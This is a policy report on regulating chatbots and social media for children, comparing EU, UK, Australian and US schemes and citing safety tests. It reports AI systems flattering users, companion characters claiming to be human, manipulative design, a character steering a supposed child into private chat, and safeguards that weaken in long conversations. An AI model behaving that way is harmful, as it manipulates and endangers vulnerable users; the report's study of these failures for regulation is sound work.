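The code uses "manipulation" to mean the distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. A companion chatbot that made teenagers dependent on it would perhaps count if it affected millions of them, but not if it affected only one. The code also lists public mental health and child sexual abuse material among the other risks that a company should consider, but sets no specific safeguards for them.

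Its reporting rules may be more useful. A signatory must tell the Commission about serious incidents involving its most advanced models, including deaths and serious harm to a person's mental health. If a chatbot contributed to a child's suicide, the company might have to report the death. Neither the Australian codes nor the UK Act has given regulators regular reports of this kind about chatbots.

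The code mostly does not cover companion apps because it applies to model makers, and an app company that licenses a model and gives it a flirtatious personality is usually not the maker. The AI Act separately bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a companion app, but the code contains no guidance on how to comply with it.

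The Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a model company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### How the schemes measure up

The table compares the three schemes on the four conditions for successful co-regulation described earlier.

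| Condition | COPPA safe harbours | IWF | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the firms that matter | No, joining is optional | Yes in the UK, but most hosts are abroad | Most big model makers, few companion apps |
| Outsiders can observe compliance | Yes, by testing the app | Yes, the page is up or down | Partly, as much of the reporting is confidential |
| Firms fear something worse | Less once certified | Yes, prosecution | Fines, so far untested |
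| Someone able to check | Yes, but the firms pay the checker | Yes | The AI Office, so far untested |

COPPA is the most worrying comparison for chatbots because it met the second condition and still performed badly. Anyone could test compliance with its rules, but that protects children only if somebody has a reason to do so. Academics could detect trackers in thousands of apps with automated tests, while TRUSTe, whose customers paid it to look for trackers, allegedly didn't run the scans.

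Industry-funded schemes can work, since member companies also provide much of the IWF's funding. But the IWF's job is to find illegal images, and it does not sell its members legal protection, whereas a COPPA certifier does and loses the next year's fee for each product it rejects.

The UK and Australia avoid this problem because neither uses private certifiers. But both rely on companies to rate their own risks, which costs less than hiring a certifier and is no more independent.

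Otherwise the Australian and British results look fairly typical. Age checks on pornography sites spread for some of the same reasons that British hosts removed abuse images. In both cases the rule was clear, and anyone could see who had broken it. The IWF never had to judge whether a long conversation was bad for a child, so its success is only weak evidence that an industry body could do so.

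## Is chatbot behaviour harder to govern by code than social media content?

A code for chatbots is harder to write than a code for social media posts, because a long series of replies can harm a child even if each one looks acceptable. But chatbots should be easier to change, because a chatbot company produces every reply its users see and can alter all future replies at once, while a social network has to deal with whatever millions of people post. However, outsiders can't easily check how a chatbot behaves.

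### How a reply differs from a post

Everyone who opens a social media post sees the same words or picture and can report it. Once a moderator has judged the post, software can look for copies. The Internet Watch Foundation's lists of known abuse images depend on this matching.

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, usually in private, so nobody else is there to report it. Its replies also vary, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, weighted by how likely each possible word is. A chatbot may refuse a request and agree to the same one a minute later, so a single test shows only one of many possible replies. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran each scripted conversation 30 or 100 times on each of six models.

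Earlier context also affects what a chatbot says and whether its reply is harmful. The model takes in the conversation so far, hidden instructions from the company (the "system prompt") and sometimes notes from previous chats. A moderator who saw only the reply "That sounds like a good plan" could not tell whether the chatbot was approving a revision timetable or a 14-year-old's plan to stop eating.

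Some chatbot behaviour is still simple enough for a code to govern. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking several companion characters in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", while one on another service, Nastia, said it was "not quite human". A one-line rule could require chatbots to answer this question truthfully when a child asks, and anyone could test whether they comply.

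### Harm without a harmful message

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot most evenings that her friends don't like her. The chatbot replies with sympathy, agrees that they sound cruel and says it will always be there for her. After two months she has stopped seeing her friends. None of the replies encouraged self-harm or contained anything sexual, so a filter for the five kinds of material in Australia's codes would not have blocked any of them.

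Ofcom raises this kind of slow harm in *Artificial Intimacy*. According to a summary by Children of the Digital Age, a chatbot can appear attentive, adapt to what a user has told it before and offer reassurance. These qualities are presumably also why people enjoy talking to chatbots. A rule about single messages can't address their combined effect.

*TherapyProbe* (2026), which simulated conversations with mental health chatbots, sorts their failures into 23 patterns. Several of these would look kind in a single reply. The chatbot may echo a user's unhappiness without suggesting any way to cope, agree that a situation is as catastrophic as the user fears, or encourage the user to go over bad events at length.

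Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is better documented. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Peart and colleagues, found that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, participants given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Flattery therefore seems able to change whom adults would ask for personal advice within weeks, and there is no obvious reason to expect teenagers to be more resistant.

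Companies can't simply filter out sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people. According to the Open Data Institute, the training that causes it is bound up with the training that makes models useful. The institute adds that no regulator has issued specific guidance on sycophancy as a separate risk.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) offers several hypotheses about the causes of dependence for others to test, including that a relationship with a companion has no natural end.

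Regulators could write rules about a chatbot's design more easily than rules about outcomes such as dependence. For example, a code could ban a particular guilt-inducing goodbye message. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counted 276 "dark patterns" in five popular companion apps, meaning designs that manipulate people into actions such as spending more or staying longer. It also found 171 instances of the apps presenting themselves as human-like. These counts show that an outsider can find and list such features, though not that the features hurt anyone.

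Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* argues that sexual content "was never the core of the harm". On this view, age limits on sexual features would miss general assistants that people use as companions. The point about general assistants is right, since many children use them for personal matters. But the claim about sexual content is overstated, because sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is harmful whether or not she becomes attached to the character.

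Other areas of law can deal with patterns of behaviour. In England and Wales, coercive control of a partner becomes a crime when the behaviour is repeated or continuous, even if each incident looks minor. Australia's new provision on emotional dependence takes a similar approach. But a criminal court examines one relationship after the fact, with the help of witnesses, whereas a code has to set out in advance what a company must build for millions of users.

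Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. Jafari and colleagues, also cited by Peart and colleagues, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. The psychiatrists showed poor agreement because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context.

Social media has a version of this problem, since a feed can harm a child through hundreds of gloomy videos that would each be acceptable alone. A feed is therefore a fairer comparison for a chatbot than a single post is. Chatbots look less unusual on that comparison, but it is hardly encouraging, because the UK Act has barely changed what feeds show children.

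### Tests with simulated teenagers

The most detailed recent test is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, on subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. One language model played the teenager and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots.

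The researchers ran the scenarios under two conditions. In one, they gave the chatbot no added instructions. In the other, they used a system prompt to tell it that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and discourage emotional dependence.

| Failure rate | No added instructions | Instructions for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
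| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Instructions helped most with behaviour they specifically prohibited. They did not make the chatbots better at noticing hints that a teenager might be suicidal, and when self-harm came up, the chatbots failed to respond properly about three quarters of the time with or without the instructions. The fall in failures on dependence overstates the improvement, because many replies moved only from "fail" to "partial". The share that fully met the standard rose from about 4% to about 18%.

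The overall rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. In a comparison that counted the versions separately, without added instructions, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. The 43.3% figure therefore probably overstates the failures a teenager would meet in one conversation.

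Chatbots failed more often when the teenager pushed back. When the teenager argued with a chatbot's refusal to diagnose a mental health condition, failures on that criterion rose by 11.8 percentage points without the added instructions and 9.9 points with them. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions but only 1.6 points with them. Real teenagers argue and turn down help, so a test that asks each question once will tend to make a chatbot look safer than it is.

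Some chatbots also record their reasoning before they reply. In one case, Grok 4.7's reasoning included both the fact that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm and a plan not to ask about it. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required, and 14% when it planned every step. A code that only required chatbots to detect signs of self-harm might therefore achieve little.

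No real teenager took part in these tests. The researchers accessed the chatbots through developer APIs, so the results may differ from what a child would get in an app with its own filters and instructions. The automated grader's judgements matched those of clinicians well on whether a criterion applied, but less closely on whether a reply met it.

Tests on live child accounts can check more of the product, though the available examples are much smaller. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old on Character.AI. During a sexual exchange, a filter caught a message from a character who claimed to be 21, and the character then tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat. In a separate test of ChatGPT's warnings to parents, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.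 Four accounts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the warnings can fail, which a test through a developer connection would not have revealed.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide to how AI companies handle the subject, reports that Anthropic has also discussed this problem publicly. All the companies it discusses have filters that respond to words or phrases about suicide in a single message. But a user can gradually get a model to break its rules, and a chatbot with memory can carry delusions from one conversation to the next.

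Peart and colleagues tested one reason for the weakness. They wrote two versions of a conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend. In one, the user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in a single message at the end. In the other, the same signs appear across 21 messages. Support workers with at least five years' experience decided how strongly the chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting help to dealing with the danger before helping with the task.

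The researchers ran just over 7,000 such conversations, and the table shows the share in which each model's final reply met that standard. The study's other conversations contained no signs of distress.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
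| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers' standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 met it in only 3% of the conversations with scattered signs of distress, but suggested some kind of support in 71%. Grok 4.3 is more worrying because it did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these conversations.

A Claude model graded the replies, including those from the two Claude models in the test. Bias in its grading probably doesn't explain the gap, because one of the researchers graded 80 of the replies independently and agreed closely with it. The study can't show how any of these products treats a known child, because it did not use the companies' own apps and the user in the script writes like a young person but never gives an age.

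Both versions of the conversation were equally long when the researchers graded the final reply, so the difference comes from scattering the signs. Other studies suggest that length also matters. Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements into real therapy transcripts after as many as 200 turns, and models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later these appeared in the conversation.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found something similar with hateful beliefs. It held 180 conversations with ten AI systems and examined 1,800 responses, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). About one in 30 responses from mainstream chatbots was high-risk. Potentially harmful responses became more likely as the conversations went on, and companions posed more risk than assistants. These conversations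 had at most ten prompts, far fewer than a teenager who talks to a companion every night would probably send.

However, in another study that Peart and colleagues cite, chatbots became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, although 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting. The small gap for the Claude models also suggests that developers can limit the problem. Peart and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's guidelines, under which Claude should protect a user's interests even when the user has asked for something else, may help, but they can't confirm this from their data.

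### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a regulator holds 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, the regulator would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure.

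The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations, most of which are probably about things like homework. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If that share applied to conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would include only four or five such conversations, and finding no failures would be very weak evidence of how the chatbot handles suicide.

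A regulator can do much better by choosing what to test. Suppose all 3,000 test conversations concerned suicidal planning and none failed. About 1,500 of a million real conversations a day would concern suicidal planning, and a failure rate of 0.1% would allow one or two failures a day among those. But the test covers only a danger that somebody thought to test for, and the regulator would need the company's records to know how common such conversations are.

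Small samples are much less of a problem when a chatbot fails often. If it mishandles half of conversations about suicide, 100 tests are enough to estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points. Given the failure rates that Mock and colleagues found, a regulator could expose many of today's weaknesses on a modest budget, but it would need far more tests to certify that a chatbot was safe.

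### After the next update

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the company then replaces the model, the 3,000 clean conversations no longer put a reliable limit on the chatbot's failure rate, even if the new model is better.

Chatbot behaviour can change a lot between versions, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. An audit of the earlier versions would have made the newer ones look much worse than they were.

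Updating a chatbot's model doesn't always reduce failures. In the SAFE-Teen tests of 18 chatbots, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate when no instructions were added, at 62.4%. When instructions for teenagers were added, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest, at 43.6%. Moving from 3.6 to 3.8 could therefore have raised or reduced failures, depending on the hidden instructions. A company can change those instructions at any time without renaming the product.

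Academic researchers have trouble keeping up with new models. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in June and July 2026. By the time their results appeared in November, Mock and colleagues had already tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7.

Social networks change too, and a new recommendation system can make an old audit of a feed useless. But an update doesn't change the posts, so a moderator's decision that a video is harmful still holds, while chatbot regulators have no such past decisions to rely on.

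### One company controls every reply

The strongest reason to think chatbots are easier to govern is that their providers have more control over what children see. A chatbot company can check a reply before it reaches the child and replace it if it is dangerous, without deleting anyone's opinion. A social network has to judge what millions of users say, often after other people have seen it.

Most chatbot companies can also read their users' conversations, whereas Meta's encryption prevents it from reading many private messages between users. A typical chatbot app sends the user's words to a company's servers so that the model can answer them, and the company can keep a record of both sides. It could check a month of conversations for signs of dependence that a parent or teacher would struggle to notice.

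A chatbot company can change its product for everyone. In the study by Mock and colleagues, added instructions reduced failures for all 18 chatbots without anyone retraining a model. A social network can't change how its users behave by adding instructions to its software. The chatbot instructions depended on knowing that the user was a teenager, so age checks could make a chatbot's behaviour safer as well as keep children away from some content. A company without reliable age checks could give everyone the cautious version, though some adults would dislike it.

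*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how the makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, use this control. A system separate from the model that writes the replies checks users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it confirms a risk, the app displays crisis resources and routes to human help. The chatbot also enters a more closely monitored mode for up to five turns, or until the session ends. The design shows that a company can build a safeguard that doesn't depend on the chatbot recognising the risk itself, though five turns is a short time for a teenager who has been unhappy for weeks.

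This control has drawbacks. Records that help a company notice a distressed child also contain her secrets. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, in a deal that depends on transferring the records without asking users again. A company that can reduce users' dependence also may not want to, if attached users pay for longer.

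#### Where nobody controls every copy

The argument is much weaker for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which performed worst in the Peart study when the signs of distress came in one message. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't see its conversations, add a filter or force an update. If the developer discovers that the model encourages self-harm, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working.

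An app company that runs such a model still controls its own service. It can write the system prompt, screen messages and replies, and keep records. A regulator can hold the company responsible for these tasks even if it did not help train the model, though a company with seven employees may not be able to do them well.

A teenager with a powerful enough computer could run a model at home, leaving no provider to assess the risks or receive an order from eSafety. Codes can't do much about this, although most children will probably keep using the apps that are easiest to install. The argument from provider control therefore applies well to ChatGPT, less well to small companion apps and not at all to a model on a child's own computer.

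### What can a regulator verify?

Company reports contain information that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. Only a company can say how many children return every day for months, how often its filters intervene or when it last changed the system prompt.

But the company also decides what to measure. OpenAI's 93% came from its own tests, in conversations where the distress was clear. GPT-5.5, a later model, met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations where the signs were scattered. The tests used different standards and covered different subjects, so both figures can be correct. A regulator that had only OpenAI's figure would know very little about how the product responds to a child who reveals her problems gradually.

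A regulator's own tests avoid this weakness. Australia's new law appears to let investigators use child accounts, so they would see the product as a child does, with its age checks, filters and hidden instructions in place. They could also choose the awkward cases that a company might leave out. But a few investigators can't reproduce months of conversation with thousands of different teenagers, so their tests will find obvious failures more easily than those that develop slowly. In the UK, Ofcom can't yet take action under the Online Safety Act over some private one-to-one chatbots.

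The power to examine AI systems directly, which Inman Grant called for in November 2026, would help with this. According to Telecompaper, she wants greater visibility into the "underlying systems, processes and outcomes" of online services. She was asking for more power for offices like her own, but the testing evidence supports her. A regulator with that access could compare the version it tested with the one children are using, and check whether the company's records show the same failures.

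Giving a regulator access to records would raise a privacy problem, because children tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes the same conflict between privacy and sharing data to assess suicide risk. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by asking for counts instead of transcripts, or by running its own test conversations inside the company's system. But someone would still have to read at least some conversations to know whether the company is counting the right things.

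Partial records can also mislead. Children of the Digital Age describes a review of young people's chatbot use in which the researchers could see what users typed but not the replies. They could learn what teenagers wanted to talk about, but not whether the chatbot had helped or harmed them.

A regulator would learn a lot from seeing a chatbot's hidden instructions, even without reading children's conversations. In the SAFE-Teen tests, one set of instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Parents and regulators can't be sure from outside whether the chatbot on a child's phone has similar instructions.

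## Which changes to co-regulation would answer its failures?

The Australian and British schemes have gone wrong in several ways, and no single reform would fix them all. A regulator that writes its own codes, for instance, still can't collect a fine from a company registered in Belize. The table matches each failure with its most direct remedy.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drafting | A deadline, after which a default code takes effect | The regulator has to write rules before it has heard much from companies |
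| Weak drafts | Codes written by the regulator | The regulator knows the products less well and may be too cautious |
| Gaps in scope | Duties that apply whatever the technology | Companies are less sure what the law requires |
| Self-reported compliance | Independent audits and the regulator's own tests | Money, and some loss of privacy for users |
| Uncollected fines | A local representative, and orders that cut off income until a company pays | Small foreign services may leave |
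| Providers that leave but stay within reach | App store and payment controls | More power for Apple, Google and payment companies |
| A regulator that is slow to act | Lawsuits by the families of harmed children | Courts act after the harm, and small companies may be unable to pay |

### Deadlines and default codes

Under the Australian procedure, a late or inadequate draft gives the industry more time without rules. A default code would reverse that incentive to delay. Suppose eSafety had published one for chatbots on 1 July 2024, when it asked for drafts, and said the code would bind everyone unless the associations produced something at least as protective by the original deadline of 19 December. With the usual six months' notice, rules would have applied from about 19 June 2025, almost nine months before the actual codes took effect.

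The default has to be strict enough that companies want to replace it rather than let it stand, but not so strict that a court or Parliament would throw it out. eSafety would have had to set it before the associations had explained what was technically possible, and would probably have got some details wrong. That seems tolerable, since companies could propose corrections and would have good reason to do so quickly.

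Having the regulator write every code is simpler and stops the industry from setting the starting point, but it doesn't guarantee strong codes. Ofcom writes the British codes, and several people who shaped the Online Safety Act think those codes require too little. Companies can still lobby a regulator or threaten to sue it. A default code that the industry can replace with a better one at least makes use of some of the companies' technical knowledge.

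### Broad duties with a few precise rules

Australia's new duty of care is the obvious remedy for gaps in scope. According to Biometric Update, the government's June proposal covered generative AI, app stores, operating systems and connected devices. With a duty that wide, a chatbot's coverage wouldn't depend on whether it has a sharing or search function, as it does under the UK Act.

A general duty is vague, and the best remedy is probably to add a few testable rules to it. One rule could require a chatbot to give crisis contacts when a user mentions suicide. The general duty would cover whatever the specific rules missed. Companies would have less certainty than under a code alone, but they would know the minimum required of them.

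### Who pays the auditor?

Independent audits are the standard remedy for self-reported compliance, but they can fail when companies choose and pay their own inspectors, as happened with American certification of children's websites. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the industry as a whole. Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom has already worked out the big companies' worldwide revenue for its own fees. A levy based on revenue would therefore need little new administration.

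The regulator's own tests cost less than full audits and can complement them. A few hundred conversations are enough to expose a chatbot that fails often, but certifying that failures are rare takes far more. Both audits and tests would need repeating after each major model update, possibly several times a year. A company the size of Nomi might not be able to afford a full audit each time, so short tests by the regulator seem more realistic for it.

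The June plan for Australia's duty of care included audit powers, alongside formal warnings, remedial directions and court action. It didn't settle who would choose the auditors or how often audits would take place.

### Companies beyond the regulator's reach

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services based outside the EU to name a legal representative in a member country, whom regulators can hold liable. A similar rule would help Ofcom find somebody to serve with legal papers. It would help less with collecting fines if the representative had no assets. A company that already ignores Ofcom's letters could also ignore this requirement, so the rule would need some means of enforcement.

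Ofcom would like to be able to cut off a company's British income until it pays, which would give the rule some force. Griffiths also suggests letting Ofcom order a provider to take interim action in urgent cases without first going to court. This might have helped when Grok's sexual images were spreading on X. Ofcom could act on incomplete evidence, however, and Griffiths accepts that the power would need limits and safeguards.

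Chub AI's exit from Australia was probably good for children. A service's departure becomes a failure when people can still get past the block, or when a fairly careful service leaves and its users move to a careless one.

App stores can help with both. They can check a user's age once for many apps, and can remove an app whose maker doesn't answer letters. Developers can't easily ignore a store, as Google's rules for children's apps and Apple's removal of Talkie suggest. But many companion services also run in a web browser, which app stores don't control. Store controls also give more power to Apple and Google, which sell their own chatbots or put chatbots on their phones.

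### Direct statutes: California's SB 243

California legislated directly instead of using industry codes. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first broad American state law on companion chatbots to include specific protections for children. It became binding about 11 months after its introduction in January 2025, while Australia's chatbot codes took 20 months. Legislation was faster than co-regulation in this case, contrary to the usual claim.

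The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This could include a general assistant, however its maker advertises it. The law exempts customer service bots and many video game characters.

An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
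- keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those children or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

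Australia's code for stand-alone chatbots has no equivalent of the second requirement. The requirements for children are weaker than they look, because they depend on the operator knowing a user's age and the law doesn't require an age check. A company that never asks users their age may not have to give a 13-year-old any reminders. The wording on sexual material also seems to exclude much written role-play, a gap similar to the one in the UK Act.

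Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. A family could therefore sue over a missing crisis protocol without waiting for a regulator to act.

There is little evidence yet on compliance. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Even those figures will be hard to interpret, because a high number of referrals could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that it has many distressed users. Outsiders can already check whether a company has published its protocol, but publication doesn't show that the chatbot follows it. The tests with simulated teenagers described earlier give some reason for doubt, although they used a clinical standard much stricter than California's.

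A statute can also end up weak. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction. Common Sense Media withdrew its support after late amendments. It preferred another bill, AB 1064, which would have let children use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on children using such products. So companies can weaken rules they don't write, though they have to do it in front of elected politicians.

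Washington state went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which applies from January 2027. It requires hourly reminders for children and restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", such as prompting a child to come back for emotional support. That restriction addresses dependence much more directly than a ban on explicit pictures does. It also covers specific behaviour that testers can look for, which a general rule against dependence would not.

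### What lawsuits have changed

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The opposite ruling might have ended many similar cases before anyone saw the companies' internal documents.

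The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. More families have since sued OpenAI.

Several product changes came soon after lawsuits.

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
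| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | The company announces new safety features, including a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate model for under-18s |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | It launches parental controls the following month |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI, and the FTC questions chatbot companies | In October it announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |

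The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuits had some effect, but it doesn't show they were the only cause. By October 2025, Character.AI was also facing questions from the FTC, notices from eSafety and proposals in Congress to ban companion chatbots for children. Some of the features may already have been in development, since a company can't build a new model for teenagers in three days.

Litigation has nevertheless produced the largest change on record at an AI companion company, Character.AI, although no rule required the change. Court cases can also reveal internal documents that a company would never include in a report to a regulator. But they begin only after a child has died or been injured, and parents then have to show that the chatbot contributed, which is difficult when a teenager had other troubles.

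Lawsuits may also end without a public ruling on fault. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. Other companies learned that such cases can be expensive, but not what a safe design would have looked like.

State attorneys general have also sued both companies. Kentucky's case against Character.AI, filed in January 2026, relies partly on consumer protection law. A state can argue that a company misled parents about how safe its product was, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It also has more money than most families, and can ask a court to order changes for every child in the state. These cases therefore resemble regulation, except that a judge decides the rules after the fact.

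Private lawsuits would do little about Nomi or Chub AI, because lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little reason to pursue such small companies. Lawsuits can therefore usefully supplement regulation of the biggest companies, but they are a poor substitute for regulating smaller ones.

### Australia's under-16 law as a test

If industry drafting were the main reason for weak results, a law written entirely by Parliament should do better. Australia has such a law, which since 10 December 2025 has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. It does not penalise children or parents.

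Australia's social media ban had a large initial effect. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures count accounts rather than children, and some of the accounts had been inactive. Meta's count was 1.5 million teenage accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

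Surveys show a much smaller change in children's lives.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parents: child aged 8 to 15 has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children aged 10 to 15: have an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children aged 10 to 15: used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The parents answered in January and early February, and the children in March and April. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives the children's figures, which come from a follow-up survey of 803 children. Parents reported a proportional fall in accounts nearly twice as large as the children did. The surveys cover different ages, and some children may have opened new accounts between the two surveys. Parents may also know less about their children's habits than they did, since Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that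 their awareness decreased after the ban.

The use figure includes children who browsed without logging in or used a relative's profile. The law doesn't forbid either, so a platform could comply fully and still have many young viewers.

But many children kept their accounts. About 69% of parents whose child had an Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok account before the ban said the child still had it. Complaints to eSafety about cyberbullying and image-based abuse on under-16s' accounts were no lower in January and February 2026 than a year earlier.

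eSafety found that the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and that parents felt less pressure to allow it. These gains might make the rule easier to enforce later, if children come to see an account as less essential.

#### How children kept their accounts

Most children who kept using the platforms did not need a clever workaround. Two thirds of parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked for the child's age, and half of the children with accounts said the same. Independent research supports this. Angus and Parker, in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem*, describe a study that followed more than 400 teenagers and found that over 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Among those who tried to use one, 15% to 19% reported using a fake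 account and 6% to 11% a private browser.

eSafety's update also describes what happened when platforms did check. At least one invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. The check could be a facial estimate, which is least reliable for people close to the age limit. A 14-year-old who looked older could turn an honest account into a supposedly adult one.

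Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at a facial age check, although recommended practice is no more than five. Even the recommended limit looks generous. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five attempts and 65% after ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, since the face stays the same, but a child can vary them by changing the lighting or putting on make-up.

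Parents sometimes tried to report an account without success. In one example eSafety gives, a platform asks a mother for a lawyer's letter to prove she is the child's parent. The same platforms did not always require such proof from someone vouching that a child was 16.

#### Slow enforcement, then stronger powers

By March 2026, eSafety had sent 23 legal demands for information to ten platforms. It was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement for at least some of them by mid-year. On 20 October, more than ten months after the law began, nobody had filed a case. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Communications Minister Anika Wells said the Commissioner was preparing to take all five services to the Federal Court.

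One difficulty is proving that a company failed to comply. eSafety has to show that the company's systems as a whole fell short of reasonable steps, and finding children on the platform isn't enough to show that. A court would judge the systems in light of the technology available and the company's circumstances. eSafety's *Early days* (2026), which presents the three-month survey results, therefore states that it does not assess whether any platform complied.

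The law had also left eSafety poorly equipped to get that evidence. In July, it could make platforms answer questions but could not demand the documents behind the answers, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*. The government introduced a bill on 29 June to change this, and the House of Representatives passed it two days later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026) records. The bill:

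- let eSafety demand documents, including board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines*)
- let it get evidence from others, such as app stores and age-check companies (Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*)
- doubled the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million
- doubled the penalty for failing to comply with a demand for information

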